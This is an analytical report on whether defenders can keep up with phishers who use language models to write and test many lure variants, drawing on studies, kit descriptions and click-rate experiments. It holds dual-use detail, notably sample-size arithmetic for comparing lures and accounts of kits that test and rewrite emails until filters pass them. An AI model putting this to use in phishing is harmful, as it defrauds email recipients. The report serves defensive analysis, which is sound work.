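# Can defenders keep pace with attackers who run rapid phishing experiments?

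## Phishing, filters and message tests

Phishing is fraud in which an attacker sends a message posing as a bank, an employer or a colleague and tries to make the reader click a link, reply, pay, or type a password into a fake page. Some attackers target particular people, but it is more common to send one story to thousands or millions of addresses and rely on volume. Most phishing arrives by email, though attackers also use text messages and phone calls.

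A phishing message is called a lure. In *SoK*, a survey of phishing text produced by language models, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) divide the lure into a pretext (your account is suspended), a requested action (verify it), some pressure to comply (within thirty minutes) and the link or attachment that makes the action possible. Changing the wording, the pretext or the supposed sender creates a new variant. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write variants in seconds. An attacker with a hundred versions of a message can send them all, watch which ones work and drop the rest. Whether defenders can keep up depends a good deal on what each side can see during this process.

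### The path of one message

Mail providers, recipients' employers, the companies that attackers impersonate, and web browser makers all defend against phishing, but they share information imperfectly. Each sees different parts of an attack, and some can see signs of one before the first email goes out.

An attacker usually begins by setting up a fake website, often from a ready-made kit. In *Sunrise to Sunset*, Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied fake sites that imitated one large financial company between October 2018 and September 2019. Many of the pages loaded images from the company's servers or sent victims to its real site afterwards, so the company's logs recorded the visits. The earliest visits to a site came on average about an hour before the first victim's, and Oest and colleagues attribute them to attackers testing the site.

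The best evidence on what bulk senders learn when they send their messages is old, and it comes from researchers who got inside criminal networks. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, ran relay machines inside Storm, a botnet (a network of infected computers under criminal control), and swapped the links in its spam for links to harmless copies of the advertised sites. For each address, Storm's machines reported either a delivery or an error code. In a campaign for an online pharmacy, the mail went out to 347.6 million addresses, and mail servers accepted about 82.7 million messages, or 23.8%. Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues, in *The Underground Economy of Spam*, found an acceptance rate of 30.3% in records they obtained in 2010 from another botnet, Cutwail. Nonexistent addresses caused more than half of the failures there, and blocklists of known spam sources caused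 16.9%. Some mail servers returned errors showing that they had flagged the content as spam. The mail provider, meanwhile, sees the sending machine, the text and the links across all its customers at once.

A server may accept a message and then put it in a junk folder, usually without the sender knowing. Kanich and colleagues could not estimate how much of the pharmacy mail reached inboxes overall, but in their test accounts at three large webmail services, well under 0.01% of it did. At this stage, the attacker gets no response through the feedback channel, the route by which they learn what happened to a message. That could mean the message went to a junk folder, nobody read it, or the reader saw through the trick. Readers who see through it may report the message, which informs the defender but not the attacker. These reports are slow to arrive. Oest and colleagues measured an average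 of 9.62 hours between the start of an email campaign and the first report from a recipient.

A click gives the attacker the first clear signal, because the visit appears in the fake site's own logs. The pharmacy campaign drew 10,522 visits from apparent humans. That is a click rate of 0.003% of messages sent, or 0.013% of messages that mail servers accepted, so a click rate is hard to interpret without knowing which messages it counts. The logs also include automated traffic. Security companies run programs that open links in suspected spam, and these made 87% of the page requests to the pharmacy site. Defenders can also act at this point. Two hours after defenders detected a site, browser warnings had made it less than half as effective.

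The last step is the stolen password or the payment. Of the 10,522 visitors to the pharmacy, 28 tried to buy something. Oest and colleagues found that at least 7.42% of the identifiable customers who visited a fake page later suffered a fraudulent transaction, on average 5.19 days after the visit. An attacker who wants to know which lure earns the most, rather than which draws the most clicks, therefore has to wait days. The bank also sees the fraud and can trace it back to the page.

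Attackers use some stolen accounts to send more phishing. Springer, Senkowski and colleagues (2026), in *A Case Study of a Phishing Cluster Targeting German Universities*, traced one group of attacks for more than three years across 93 universities, 58 of them German. The attackers logged in with staff passwords and sent further phishing through the universities' own mail systems.

### What a filter scores

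That trick works because of how filters judge mail. A spam filter uses the sender, content and links to estimate how likely a message is to be unwanted or dangerous, then delivers it, diverts it to a junk folder or refuses it. According to Microsoft, its Defender for Office 365 filter checks the sender first. It refuses mail from network addresses and domains with a bad record, and slows down any address that sends many messages in a short time. It also checks whether the domain's owner has authorised the sending server, and whether an apparent colleague is someone the recipient usually writes to. Machine-learning models then score the headers, body text and links, and the software opens suspicious links on an isolated machine.

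Microsoft's software can still act against a phishing message after delivery. It checks links again when the reader clicks them, and it can remove messages from mailboxes. When it finds a malicious attachment, it blocks that file for every Office 365 customer. A lure that got past the filter may therefore stop working everywhere within hours because it was detected in a few mailboxes.

A filter makes a false positive when it treats a good message as bad, and a false negative when it lets a bad message through. Fawcett argues in *"In vivo" spam filtering* that false positives are usually far worse, since an important message may vanish without trace while a missed piece of spam is only an annoyance. Suppose the filter estimates a probability *p* that a message is bad, and losing a good message is *C* times as harmful as delivering a bad one. The expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *C* from blocking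 and *p* from delivering, so the filter should block only when *p* is above *C*/(*C* + 1). With Fawcett's illustrative ratio of ten to one, it should deliver anything it considers less than 91% likely to be spam. One early filter that Fawcett describes required a probability of 99.9% before blocking, which implies a ratio of 999 to one.

Fawcett had ordinary advertising in mind. The ratio should be lower for phishing, because a message that gets through can cost someone the money in their bank account. It is unlikely to fall to zero, because people who keep finding real mail in the junk folder start reading the junk folder. A filter that keeps email usable will therefore let through some lures that look suspicious, but not suspicious enough to block.

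### Message tests and the bandit problem

Businesses routinely test which messages work. For example, a bakery with 10,000 newsletter subscribers might have two possible subject lines. The owner sends line A to 500 subscribers chosen at random and line B to another 500 chosen the same way, then counts clicks the next day. Line A gets 30 clicks (6%) and line B gets 45 (9%), so the owner sends line B to the remaining 9,000. This is an A/B test. The random choice matters because it stops the owner from, say, sending line B to all the most loyal customers. Even so, two equally good lines would show a gap at least this wide by chance about one time in fourteen.

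The test also loses clicks among the 500 people who got the weaker line. Suppose the true rates are indeed 6% and 9%. If the owner knew the better line beforehand and sent it to everyone, the bakery could expect 900 clicks. If the owner instead tests on only 100 subscribers and sends the apparent winner to everyone else, the expected total is about 814, because so small a test picks the wrong line more than a quarter of the time. A test on 1,000 raises the total to about 875. A test on 5,000 almost never picks the wrong line, but it yields only 825 because 2,500 people receive the weaker one.

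This is an example of the multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts. In every round the learner chooses one option, or arm, and sees only that arm's reward. It doesn't learn what the other arms would have given, just as the bakery never finds out whether a subscriber who ignored line A would have opened line B. The learner has to divide its rounds between trying arms to find out which is good and using the best one so far. These need not be separate phases, and many methods shift gradually towards whichever arm is doing well. Theorists measure the result by regret, the shortfall against always playing the best single arm, which was 25 clicks in the bakery's middle-sized test.

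The textbook bandit problem assumes that playing an arm does not change it, and the bakery can more or less rely on that. A phisher's arms are lures, and every message sent is also evidence the filter can use, so the assumption looks doubtful from the start.

### What keeping pace could mean

The share of attacks that get through is a flawed measure of defense for two reasons. First, sending more messages costs attackers little, so if a filter cuts the share of lures it passes from 1% to 0.1%, an attacker can get the same number through by sending ten times as many. Second, attacks differ enormously in size. In data from Oest and colleagues, the largest 10% of attacks accounted for 89% of victims, so a defender could stop the other 90%, report a 90% success rate and spare only about 11% of victims.

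Another possible measure is response latency, the time from the first use of a lure to the moment defenders block it. Latency matters because detection came on average nearly nine hours after the first victim's visit, by which time 63% of the victims had been to the site. But it is measured separately for each web address, and attackers can change addresses. When Oest and colleagues reported the more sophisticated sites to blocklist operators, the attackers had often moved to a new address on the same server by the time the old one was listed. The largest campaign in the data ran for 259 days under at least 41 reported addresses. Blocking each address faster would have improved the measured latency even if the campaign had reached just as many victims.

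A lure's payoff is its average earnings per message sent. Its net earnings are the number of messages times the payoff, minus what the attacker spends on writing, sending and testing. The pharmacy campaign would have brought in $2,731.88, or just under $8 per million messages. Kanich and colleagues estimate that the mailing would have cost more than $25,000 at the going retail price of a little under $80 per million, a heavy loss for anyone renting the botnet. Storm's operators probably ran the campaign themselves, at roughly the cost of a few programmers. For them, the same mailing, with the same filters and 28 buyers, was plausibly a decent business.

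Net earnings also provide a way to define "keeping pace". Defenders have the advantage when cheaper testing does not raise the attacker's net earnings per lure over time. In a hypothetical example, a lure earns $0.002 per message, costs $50, and lasts 100,000 messages before defenders block it, so the attacker nets $150. Cheaper testing then finds a variant that earns $0.003 per message and cuts costs to $40, but the test traffic gets the lure blocked after 60,000 messages. The attacker now nets $140, so defenders still have the advantage even though the message is 50% better at fooling people. If the lure had lasted 80,000 messages, the attacker would have netted $200 and defenders would have lost the advantage.

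The words "over time" exclude gains that rivals soon compete away. *A Profitless Endeavor*, an economic analysis of phishing, treats victims as a shared resource that phishers overuse until the average phisher earns no more than he could doing something else. However, earnings are hard to observe, and they are a suitable measure only for attackers who want money. Springer and colleagues note that some attackers who target universities want research or intelligence instead. A spy may accept any financial loss per phishing message.

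Language models have made it almost free for mass phishers to write another variant of a message. But attackers still need machines to send from, and 90% of the Cutwail botnet's machines were on a blocklist within about 18 hours. Each test also uses up recipients, takes time to give a result, and exposes the lure to defenders. How large are these burdens, and do they grow as the attacker tests faster?

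## How to tell testing from mere variation

A large number of variants doesn't on its own show that attackers are running experiments, though people who write about AI phishing sometimes treat it as a sign that they are. Some senders reword every email only so that a filter that recognises one copy will miss the next. From the outside this looks much like testing, but it doesn't take the extra work of running an experiment.

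Both rewording and testing can raise an attacker's net earnings. The hypothetical lure from earlier cost $50 and netted $150 over 100,000 messages. If rewording doubles its life, the attacker nets $350. If testing finds a version that earns $0.003 per message over the original 100,000, the attacker nets $250, minus the cost of the test. But defenders would respond to the two differently. Reworded emails often still share a server or a link pattern that a filter can look for. An attacker who tests also needs to get results back, and defenders can interfere with that.

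### Four parts of an experiment

In this report, a mailing is an experiment if it has four parts: two or more variants, comparable groups of recipients, an outcome the sender can see for each variant, and a later choice that depends on the outcome. The bakery's newsletter test had all four, and the later choice was the owner's decision about the remaining 9,000 subscribers.

The easiest mistake in testing is to compare groups that aren't comparable. Suppose 5% of office workers click lure A and 4% click lure B, while 2% of students click A and 1% click B. Lure A is better with both groups. But if the attacker sends A to 100 office workers and 900 students, and B to 900 office workers and 100 students, A gets 23 clicks on average and B gets 37, so the attacker keeps the worse lure. Assigning recipients at random prevents this. Differences in filtering can also mislead phishers, since Gmail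 and a small firm filter emails differently, and filters that see Tuesday's emails have already seen Monday's. Researchers can plan for such problems, as in a controlled field experiment, described by the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, that compared four kinds of phishing email on 7,741 participants. It is unclear how many criminals do the same.

The outcome can be anything from an accepted delivery to a stolen password, as long as the attacker can trace it to a variant. A log that records 500 visits to a fake site, but not which email led to each visit, doesn't help the attacker choose between emails.

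The definition of testing here includes the later choice because results affect what the attacker earns only if they change what the attacker sends. The usual definition of an experiment doesn't include that choice, since a scientist can run a good experiment and never act on it.

In practice, there is no sharp line between testing and guesswork. A sender who glances at the logs and drops the email that did worst last week has learned something, but much less reliably than the bakery's owner did.

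### Two attackers with the same 1,000 emails

Suppose two attackers, Mara and Niko, have the same 1,000 variants of a phishing email. On Monday each sends every variant to 1,000 people, a million emails apiece. Ten of the variants get clicks from 1% of recipients, and the other 990 get clicks from 0.1%. Mara and Niko can each expect about 1,090 clicks.

On Tuesday Niko mails another million people in exactly the same way and gets about 1,090 more. He never opens the logs. He wanted 1,000 versions so that a filter that learned to recognise one would still have to learn the other 999.

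Mara counts Monday's clicks for each variant and keeps those with five or more. These include nearly all of the ten good variants and three or four poor ones that qualified by chance. She sends her next million emails using only these variants and can expect more than 7,500 clicks, about seven times Niko's total. This assumes that filters treat her Tuesday mail as they treated Monday's, but they might well not, since she is now using about 13 texts instead of 1,000.

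An analyst who collected every email from Monday could not tell testing from mere variation. The analyst could count the variants and show that a language model wrote them and that they paraphrase one another, but the findings would be the same for Mara and Niko. Telling them apart requires Tuesday's emails and a record of which variants people clicked on Monday.

Hiding and testing also conflict. Sending every recipient a different text is the best way to hide from a filter that matches text, but a text sent to one person gets one click or none, which is very little evidence of how good it is. Mara could get around this by comparing types of lure instead of individual texts. If half her emails pose as a bank and half as a parcel company, she can compare the two pretexts even if no two emails share a sentence. So an analyst who finds that every email is unique can't rule out testing either.

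### The Columbia, Chicago and Barracuda study

*Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) is the first large-scale measurement of how much malicious email is written by language models. The researchers, from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email security company Barracuda, analysed hundreds of thousands of malicious or unsolicited emails that Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025.

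Nobody could say for certain which of these emails a model had written. But the researchers reasoned that people wrote almost all email text before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the share of older emails that a detector flags as machine-written shows roughly how often it mistakes human writing for a model's. For example, if a detector flags 2 in every 100 old emails and 40 in every 100 new ones, then at least 38 of those 40 are probably machine-written. The method assumes that the detector makes this mistake about as often on new human writing, which could be false if people's style has changed since 2022.

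Hao and colleagues ran three detectors, calibrated against emails they had generated with models. All three showed a steady rise in the machine-written share after ChatGPT's launch. The most precise one estimated that share in April 2025 at about 51% or more for spam and about 14% for business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically poses as an executive or a supplier and asks for a payment. MIT Technology Review was still citing the spam estimate in February 2026, as Barracuda (2026) notes, but the share has probably risen since.

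Hao and colleagues found evidence that attackers use models to polish their emails and to write several versions of the same message. Barracuda's summary for customers, *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI*, goes further, saying that attackers "appear" to be testing which wordings get past defenses and attract more clicks, much as marketers do in A/B tests. Its example is two spam emails that look like rewordings of each other. CybersecAsia, a trade news site, also hedged, writing that the process sometimes "resembles" A/B testing. But Wang (2025), in a news item for the university, *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, listed A/B testing by attackers as a key finding without hedging.

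The hedged version is better. Two rewordings of one email show that the sender had variants. They don't show that similar groups received them, that the sender could see how each one did, or that the results affected the next mailing. Niko would have left the same pair of emails. According to CybersecAsia, the researchers acknowledged that they could see only the content of an attack, not how the attacker had made it. They were talking about whether a model wrote the email, but the limitation applies at least as strongly to what the sender did after sending it.

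Barracuda found that machine-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than human-written ones, but did not differ significantly in urgency. Hao, the study's lead author, told Wang that attackers were mainly using AI to improve the quality of their emails, not to change strategy. If attackers had been testing urgency as well as wording, one might expect the machine-written emails to differ in urgency by 2025. This is only weak evidence against testing, because fraudsters had years of trial and error before language models, and the usual level of urgency may already be about right for them.

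Barracuda's data are biased in the other direction, because they consist of emails that its systems detected. Attackers who test against filters and send only what gets through will leave fewer emails in the data than attackers who don't test, so the most skilful testers are the least likely to appear.

More recent figures also show variation without showing that attackers test their lures. Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) reports that the security company Huntress examined hundreds of incidents and found no two identical lures, which suggests that attackers were using AI to personalise their messages. Much of this activity came from services that rent out phishing tools to other criminals. SC Media's *EvilTokens phishing service scales attacks 1,380% with AI integration* (2026) describes one such service, which charges $600 to $1,500 for a subscription and provides a unique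 lure for each victim. Personalisation may make a lure more convincing and harder to match to known ones, but a service can offer it without comparing how well different lures work.

Cofense, another security company, found that 76% of the web addresses that began an infection in 2025 appeared only once across its customers' systems. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale*, which reports the figure, describes AI as supporting the generation, testing and rollout of campaigns. Addresses that appear only once are evidence of variation, but they may not be part of a test. A fresh address for each target can record who clicked, and it also helps an attacker get round blocklists.

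### Evidence that would settle the question

An email security company could look for testing by following one campaign over time. It would first need to recognise that differently worded emails belong together, which is often possible because attackers vary their text more than their infrastructure. Of the web addresses that Cofense saw only once, 94% ran on infrastructure that it had seen before. Links can also connect emails. *New PhaaS Platform Uses AI to Craft Phishing Lures and Mask Malicious Activity* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that the security company Abnormal AI used a distinctive link pattern to trace about 89,700 emails to one phishing service, Athena StealthRoute. The emails had gone to around 2,280 organisations in six months. The service had an AI tool for customising lures, so exact wording would have been an unreliable way to group them.

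The company would then compare what people clicked in one mailing with what the attacker sent in the next. Suppose a campaign uses 20 variants in equal numbers one week and only five of them the week after. If those five drew the most clicks, chance is an unlikely explanation, because someone who dropped 15 variants at random would keep the top five only about once in 15,500 attempts. If the attacker ignored the results, clicks in one mailing would not predict which variants appeared in the next, however many variants they wrote.

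The company should count emails as they arrive, before its filter removes any. If it counts only the emails that got through, variants the filter blocked may look like variants the attacker dropped. It should also check whether the variants that disappeared did poorly with readers or were blocked. An attacker who drops blocked variants is testing too, but is learning about filters rather than people.

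Defenders could also run their own experiment by opening the links in a few randomly chosen variants many times, so that these variants look popular in the attacker's logs. If the next mailing uses those variants more, the attacker is reading the logs.

The most direct evidence would come from the attackers' own machines. Researchers had to get at the Storm and Cutwail botnets' systems or records to learn what their operators could see. Recent takedowns may offer another chance. Microsoft took down EvilTokens in September 2026, after the service had compromised 12,000 accounts (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Microsoft takes down AI-boosted phishing tool that hit 12,000 accounts*). The operation led to two arrests and the seizure of dozens of websites. The number of compromised accounts measures the harm but doesn't show how the attackers chose their lures. Records of clicks or stolen logins for each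 lure, together with the next day's mailing instructions, would show this.

### What phishing kits advertise

Criminals can buy phishing kits that would make experiments easier. Most public knowledge of these kits comes from security companies that have studied the sellers' adverts and screenshots. The sellers want customers, and the security companies sell protection against phishing, so neither has much reason to play down what a kit can do.

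Varonis' *SpamGPT* (2025) describes a $5,000 toolkit that the company's researchers found on underground forums. Its AI assistant writes phishing emails and suggests changes, and its dashboard counts the emails sent, delivered and opened in each campaign. One module sends test emails to mailboxes the operator controls, then checks whether they landed in the inbox or the spam folder. Each test email is a probe, a message sent to learn how a filter reacts rather than to reach a victim.

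The inbox check comes fairly close to an experiment, since the operator can try a text, see where it lands, and change it before the main mailing. But the test mailboxes may not be comparable to the victims'. One SpamGPT screenshot shows 20 sending servers and four monitored mailboxes, a small sample of the places a mass mailing would go. Microsoft's filter also uses information about whom a recipient usually writes to, and an attacker's test account has a different history from a real employee's.

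The campaign statistics could support tests on people as well, if the operator sent different lures to similar lists and compared the results. Varonis mentions no feature that divides recipients at random, though a competent operator could do that by hand. Such statistics aren't very new, since Storm's machines were already reporting deliveries in 2008. A commentator in Security Boulevard's *SpamGPT Amps Up Enterprise Email Security Threats* (2025) similarly says that the infrastructure behind phishing hasn't fundamentally changed and that AI writing is the new step.

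SpamGPT's seller also guarantees that emails will reach inboxes at Gmail, Outlook, Yahoo and Microsoft 365. Varonis infers that the developers tuned the kit to get past those services' filters, but it gives no measured delivery rate, and a criminal's guarantee on an underground forum is weak evidence.

InboxPrime AI is a cheaper kit, which Abnormal AI first observed in October 2025. According to Abnormal AI's *InboxPrime AI* (2025), the developer switched from subscriptions to selling the source code for a single payment of $1,000. The kit automatically makes small changes so that no two recipients get the same email, which is variation in Niko's sense. Its spam checker also looks for features that commonly trigger filters and suggests corrections. That resembles testing, but the checker uses the kit's own criteria, so a good score is only a prediction unless the operator also sees how a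 real filter responds.

Around 1,300 people belonged to the network associated with InboxPrime AI by November 2025. Abnormal AI treats this as a sign of an active community, which it may be, but some members may never have bought the kit or sent anything with it. Abnormal AI reports no delivery or click rates, so the developer's promise of near-perfect delivery, like SpamGPT's guarantee, is only advertising.

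A more recent kit called TheMailer comes closest to the definition of an experiment. *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes it as a $6,000 toolkit that buyers host themselves. It reportedly tests emails against spam filters and rewrites the blocked ones until they reach the inbox. It also removes patterns typical of machine writing. If it works as described, it has variants, a visible outcome and a later choice that depends on that outcome, all without human involvement. The experiment is on the filter, and what attackers can learn from a filter's responses is a separate problem.

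Even a working loop of this kind could mislead its operator. The same text may reach one person's inbox and another's junk folder, because filters also weigh the sender and the recipient. Suppose each rewrite of a lure has a 10% chance of reaching any given inbox, and no rewrite is better than the others. A kit that tries each rewrite on one mailbox will need ten attempts on average before an email gets through. It will then stop and report success, but the main mailing will still reach only 10% of inboxes. Judging such a kit requires knowing how often the approved version reaches real recipients, and for how long.

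A phishing kit that keeps rewriting a message until it passes the filter may also make it worse at fooling people. Demands for immediate action, for example, can both trigger a filter and make readers click. The attacker would see this loss only by tracking clicks or earnings as well as delivery.

Advertised features can also be less impressive when someone tries them. Varonis' *Meet Bluekit* (2026) describes a kit whose seller promised features including more than 40 website templates, automated purchase of web domains and an AI assistant. When Varonis looked at the assistant's output, it found draft campaigns with placeholders that an operator would still have had to fill in, according to VPNCentral's *Bluekit phishing kit turns domain setup, 2FA lures, and session hijacking into one dashboard*. Models have improved quickly, and a later kit could easily do better, but the example is a reason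 to wait for measurements before believing a list of features.

The inbox tests in these kits are at least plausible, because an attacker can run them on a few of their own mailboxes. Finding out which lure people click is harder, since the attacker has to send the lures to real people, most of whom won't respond.

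## The cost of learning what people click

Criminals rarely publish their results, so the best evidence on which lures people click comes from researchers who have sent harmless ones to real inboxes. Their experiments show roughly how much better one kind of lure can be than another. The larger that gap is, the fewer people an attacker must write to before noticing it.

### A phishing test on 7,741 university staff

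*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports the field experiment that BIFOLD described. The experiment was part of the regular phishing training at TU Braunschweig, a German university. The 7,741 participants included researchers, administrators, technicians and student workers. Anyone who clicked a link landed on a page explaining the exercise.

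The researchers started with what an outside attacker would have, a list of email addresses and a search engine. They found public information linked to 4,010 of the addresses. They couldn't personalise emails to the other 3,731 people, so they randomly assigned each person one of two generic emails, either a password-reset message adapted from the university's earlier training or a survey invitation written by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

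The researchers picked 100 of the 4,010 people with public information at random to receive emails written by hand. A senior researcher spent five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing the email. The team sorted the remaining 3,910 into three equal groups by how much information the search had found, and chose 200 people at random from each group to get the generic emails as a control. The other 3,310 got personalised emails from a chain of small language models running on the researchers' own hardware. Most of these were about conferences, collaborations and seminars.

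| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised, by language model | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% of sent |
| Personalised, by hand | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% of delivered |
| Generic, by language model | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% of delivered |
| Generic, by hand | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% of delivered |

Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation by language model almost tripled the click rate. That probably overstates the effect, because most people who got a generic email had no public information and may have differed in other ways, such as having dormant accounts. Of the 600 controls, who did have public information, 32 (5.3%) clicked. Compared with them, personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.9.

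The hand-written emails did better still, getting 24 clicks from 99 people. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 34%, but even 17% is well above what the language models achieved.

The models' advantage was price. Producing emails for all 4,010 addresses took about 50 hours on one graphics processor. Renting it for that long would cost roughly $100, plus $20 for web searches, or about $0.03 per email. The 100 hand-written emails took an expert nearly 12 hours.

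People with the most public information clicked on only 6.3% of delivered emails, compared with 12.1% for the middle group and 12.7% for people with the least. This surprised Czybik and colleagues, because more information about a person should make a lure more convincing. They think the cause was how the models used the information. The models repeated the facts when given a few, but when given many, they paraphrased and wrote text less specific to the person.

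Another possible explanation is that people with long public records are more careful with email. The generic emails provide a rough check on this. They drew 10 clicks from 183 deliveries both among the people with the least public information and among those with the most. This is some evidence against general wariness, but 10 clicks per group are too few to rule it out. Well-known academics may also just be tired of conference invitations. Whatever the reason, the best lure may differ between groups, and an attacker would have to test each group separately to find out.

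Two features of the experiment limit what we can infer from it about real attacks, and they bias the click rates in opposite directions. The university warned all staff a week beforehand that a phishing exercise was coming and told them to delete suspicious emails and not click the links, which probably lowered the click rates. The researchers also had the university exempt their server from its spam filter, so the rates describe emails that the filter could not block. An attacker whose emails went to junk folders would get fewer clicks per email sent. The filter might not have stopped many at first, though, since it flagged only one of the 3,949 emails that the researchers exposed it to.

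Click rates at the same university also changed over time. Two password lures in 2024 drew clicks from 5.3% and 7.0% of recipients, compared with 4.1% for the similar one in this experiment. The 2024 lures went to different sets of staff, so the comparison is rough, but an attacker can't assume that last year's measurement still holds.

### Why another experiment found 54%

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) measured much higher click rates in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*. They recruited 101 people through flyers and university mailing lists, offering a $5 gift card or donation, and randomly assigned them to four groups of about 25. The control group received a toned-down version of real spam about a research workshop, and 12% clicked. The second group all received one email written by phishing experts, and 54% clicked. The third group received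 individual emails that an AI tool researched and wrote by itself, and 54% clicked. The fourth group received individual AI emails whose research and text people could correct before sending, and 56% clicked.

The control group's results suggest that much of the difference from Braunschweig has nothing to do with AI. Heiding and colleagues expected under 5% of this group to click on the adapted spam, but 12% did. That is about three times the rate for the generic emails in Braunschweig, although it is based on only three clicks.

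There are several likely reasons. Heiding's participants had volunteered to receive what the researchers described as targeted marketing emails, whereas the Braunschweig staff were on the lookout for phishing. The volunteers had also given their affiliation and field, so the AI tool usually found the right person and useful facts. Many of the emails offered research opportunities to people at universities, and one participant explained that they were applying for similar programmes. The Braunschweig researchers had to write to every address they could find, including those of people who were on holiday or had left.

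Heiding and colleagues also used stronger models, mainly Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, while the Braunschweig models were small enough to run on one graphics processor. This could explain part of the gap, but we can't tell how much because the audiences differed too. Both sets of models are well behind those available now, so current attackers could probably exceed the 10% in Braunschweig.

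The two experiments also had different results on whether AI matches human experts. In Braunschweig, the hand-written emails got more than twice the click rate of the AI ones, while Heiding and colleagues found equal rates. But Heiding's groups had about 25 people each, so the results are consistent with the AI being up to 28 percentage points better or worse than the experts. The experts also wrote a single email for the whole group, so they weren't trying to match the AI's personalisation.

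An accident in the same experiment shows how small groups can mislead. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, a formatting error turned a large block of text into one long link. Eight of those 11 people clicked, compared with five of the 13 who got the correct version. An attacker who saw this might add formatting errors on purpose. Heiding and colleagues suggest ways the error could have helped, but warn that the result may be noise.

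### Where Microsoft's 54% comes from

A Microsoft summary sheet gives a click-through rate of 54% for AI-automated phishing and 12% for standard attempts. Both figures are now widely cited, usually with attribution to Microsoft. SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* attributes them to the company's Digital Defense Report of October 2025, along with an estimate that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (April 2026) went further by presenting the higher rate as a current observation, stating that "we are seeing click-through rates reach 54%", against roughly 12% for more traditional phishing.

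These are almost certainly Heiding's results, because all three figures match, including the "up to 50 times" for profit. The dates also fit, since Heiding and colleagues ran their tests in 2024, before Microsoft's report came out.

The 54% appears to represent about 14 volunteers at universities who clicked, although Microsoft's phrase "we are seeing" suggests that the company observed criminals getting these rates against its customers. The figure is good evidence that personalised AI lures can work far better than crude spam, but a poor estimate of how many employees would click one.

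### How many recipients a comparison takes

Suppose an attacker has two lures whose true click rates are *p₁* and *p₂*, and sends each to *n* people. The counts will depend partly on luck. The usual scientific standard is to accept a difference as real only if luck alone would produce so large a gap less than 5% of the time, and to send enough emails to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The number of recipients per variant is then

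*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

The formula comes from the standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the gap between the two measured rates. Dividing the part in square brackets by *n* and taking the square root gives the standard error. A measured gap passes the 5% test if it is at least 1.96 standard errors wide. But chance sometimes shrinks the measured gap, so it will pass four times out of five only if the true gap is 0.84 standard errors wider than that, or 2.8 in total. Setting the true gap equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for *n* gives the formula.

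The two kinds of email that language models wrote in Braunschweig had click rates of 3.7% and 10.0%. The part in square brackets is 0.0356 + 0.09 = 0.1256, and the squared gap is 0.063² = 0.00397. Dividing the first by the second and multiplying by 7.84 gives 248, so about 250 recipients per variant are enough. At $0.03 per email, testing both costs $15.

For the two generic emails, at 3.7% and 4.1%, the squared gap is only 0.000016, so a test would need about 37,000 recipients per variant. The emails would cost about $2,200. Czybik and colleagues delivered fewer than 2,000 copies of each, so their experiment couldn't show which was better.

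A third experiment gives a sense of which gaps are large. In *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024) sent one of six emails to each of 9,129 employees of a large public university, so about 1,500 people received each email. The emails appeared to come from inside the university and bypassed its filters. A communications professional and GPT-4 each wrote one email for each of three pretexts: a request from the recipient's supervisor, an offer of glasses for an upcoming solar eclipse, and a remote job.

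| Lures compared | Click rates (of sent, except in the Czybik rows) | Recipients per variant | Cost of both at $0.03 per email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bethany and colleagues: supervisor or job offer, both by a person | 21.67% and 4.47% | 56 | $3 |
| Czybik and colleagues: personalised or generic, both by language model | 10.0% and 3.7% | 250 | $15 |
| Bethany and colleagues: eclipse email by GPT-4 or by a person | 10.34% and 6.66% | 900 | $54 |
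| Czybik and colleagues: generic email by hand or by language model | 4.1% and 3.7% | 37,000 | $2,200 |
| Bethany and colleagues: job offer by GPT-4 or by a person | 4.84% and 4.47% | 51,000 | $3,050 |

Changing the pretext made a much bigger difference than changing the author, and an attacker could detect the effect of the pretext with about a hundred emails. The eclipse email is an exception, since GPT-4's version clearly beat the professional's. With the other two pretexts, the gap between authors was so small that the university had far too few employees to measure it.

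The number of recipients an attacker needs to compare two lures grows roughly as one over the square of the difference between their click rates. If the gap is half as wide, the attacker needs about four times as many recipients, and if it is a tenth as wide, about a hundred times as many. The number also depends on the click rates themselves, which is why going from a gap of 6.3 points to one of 0.4 points multiplies it by about 150, rather than the 250 that this rule alone would give.

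An attacker therefore needs far fewer recipients to find a large improvement than a small one. If an attacker started with the 3.7% lure and each new wording raised the click rate by the same proportion as an increase from 3.7% to 4.1%, ten rewordings would bring it to about 10%. Confirming all ten would take about 470,000 recipients, even if every wording tried were an improvement. The attacker could reach the same rate by personalising the emails, and confirm it with 500 recipients.

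Real attackers may be less careful, since they don't have to publish their results and can just keep whichever lure is ahead. An attacker content to choose correctly four times out of five needs only a ninth to a twelfth of the recipients in the formula, about 3,300 per variant for the two generic emails. Choosing the worse of two lures this similar would also lose few clicks, about 31 out of 317 if the attacker sent it to all 7,741 people in Braunschweig. But the rule about the squared difference still applies to these attackers, and they will often discard a small improvement by mistake.

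### Recipients are scarcer than money

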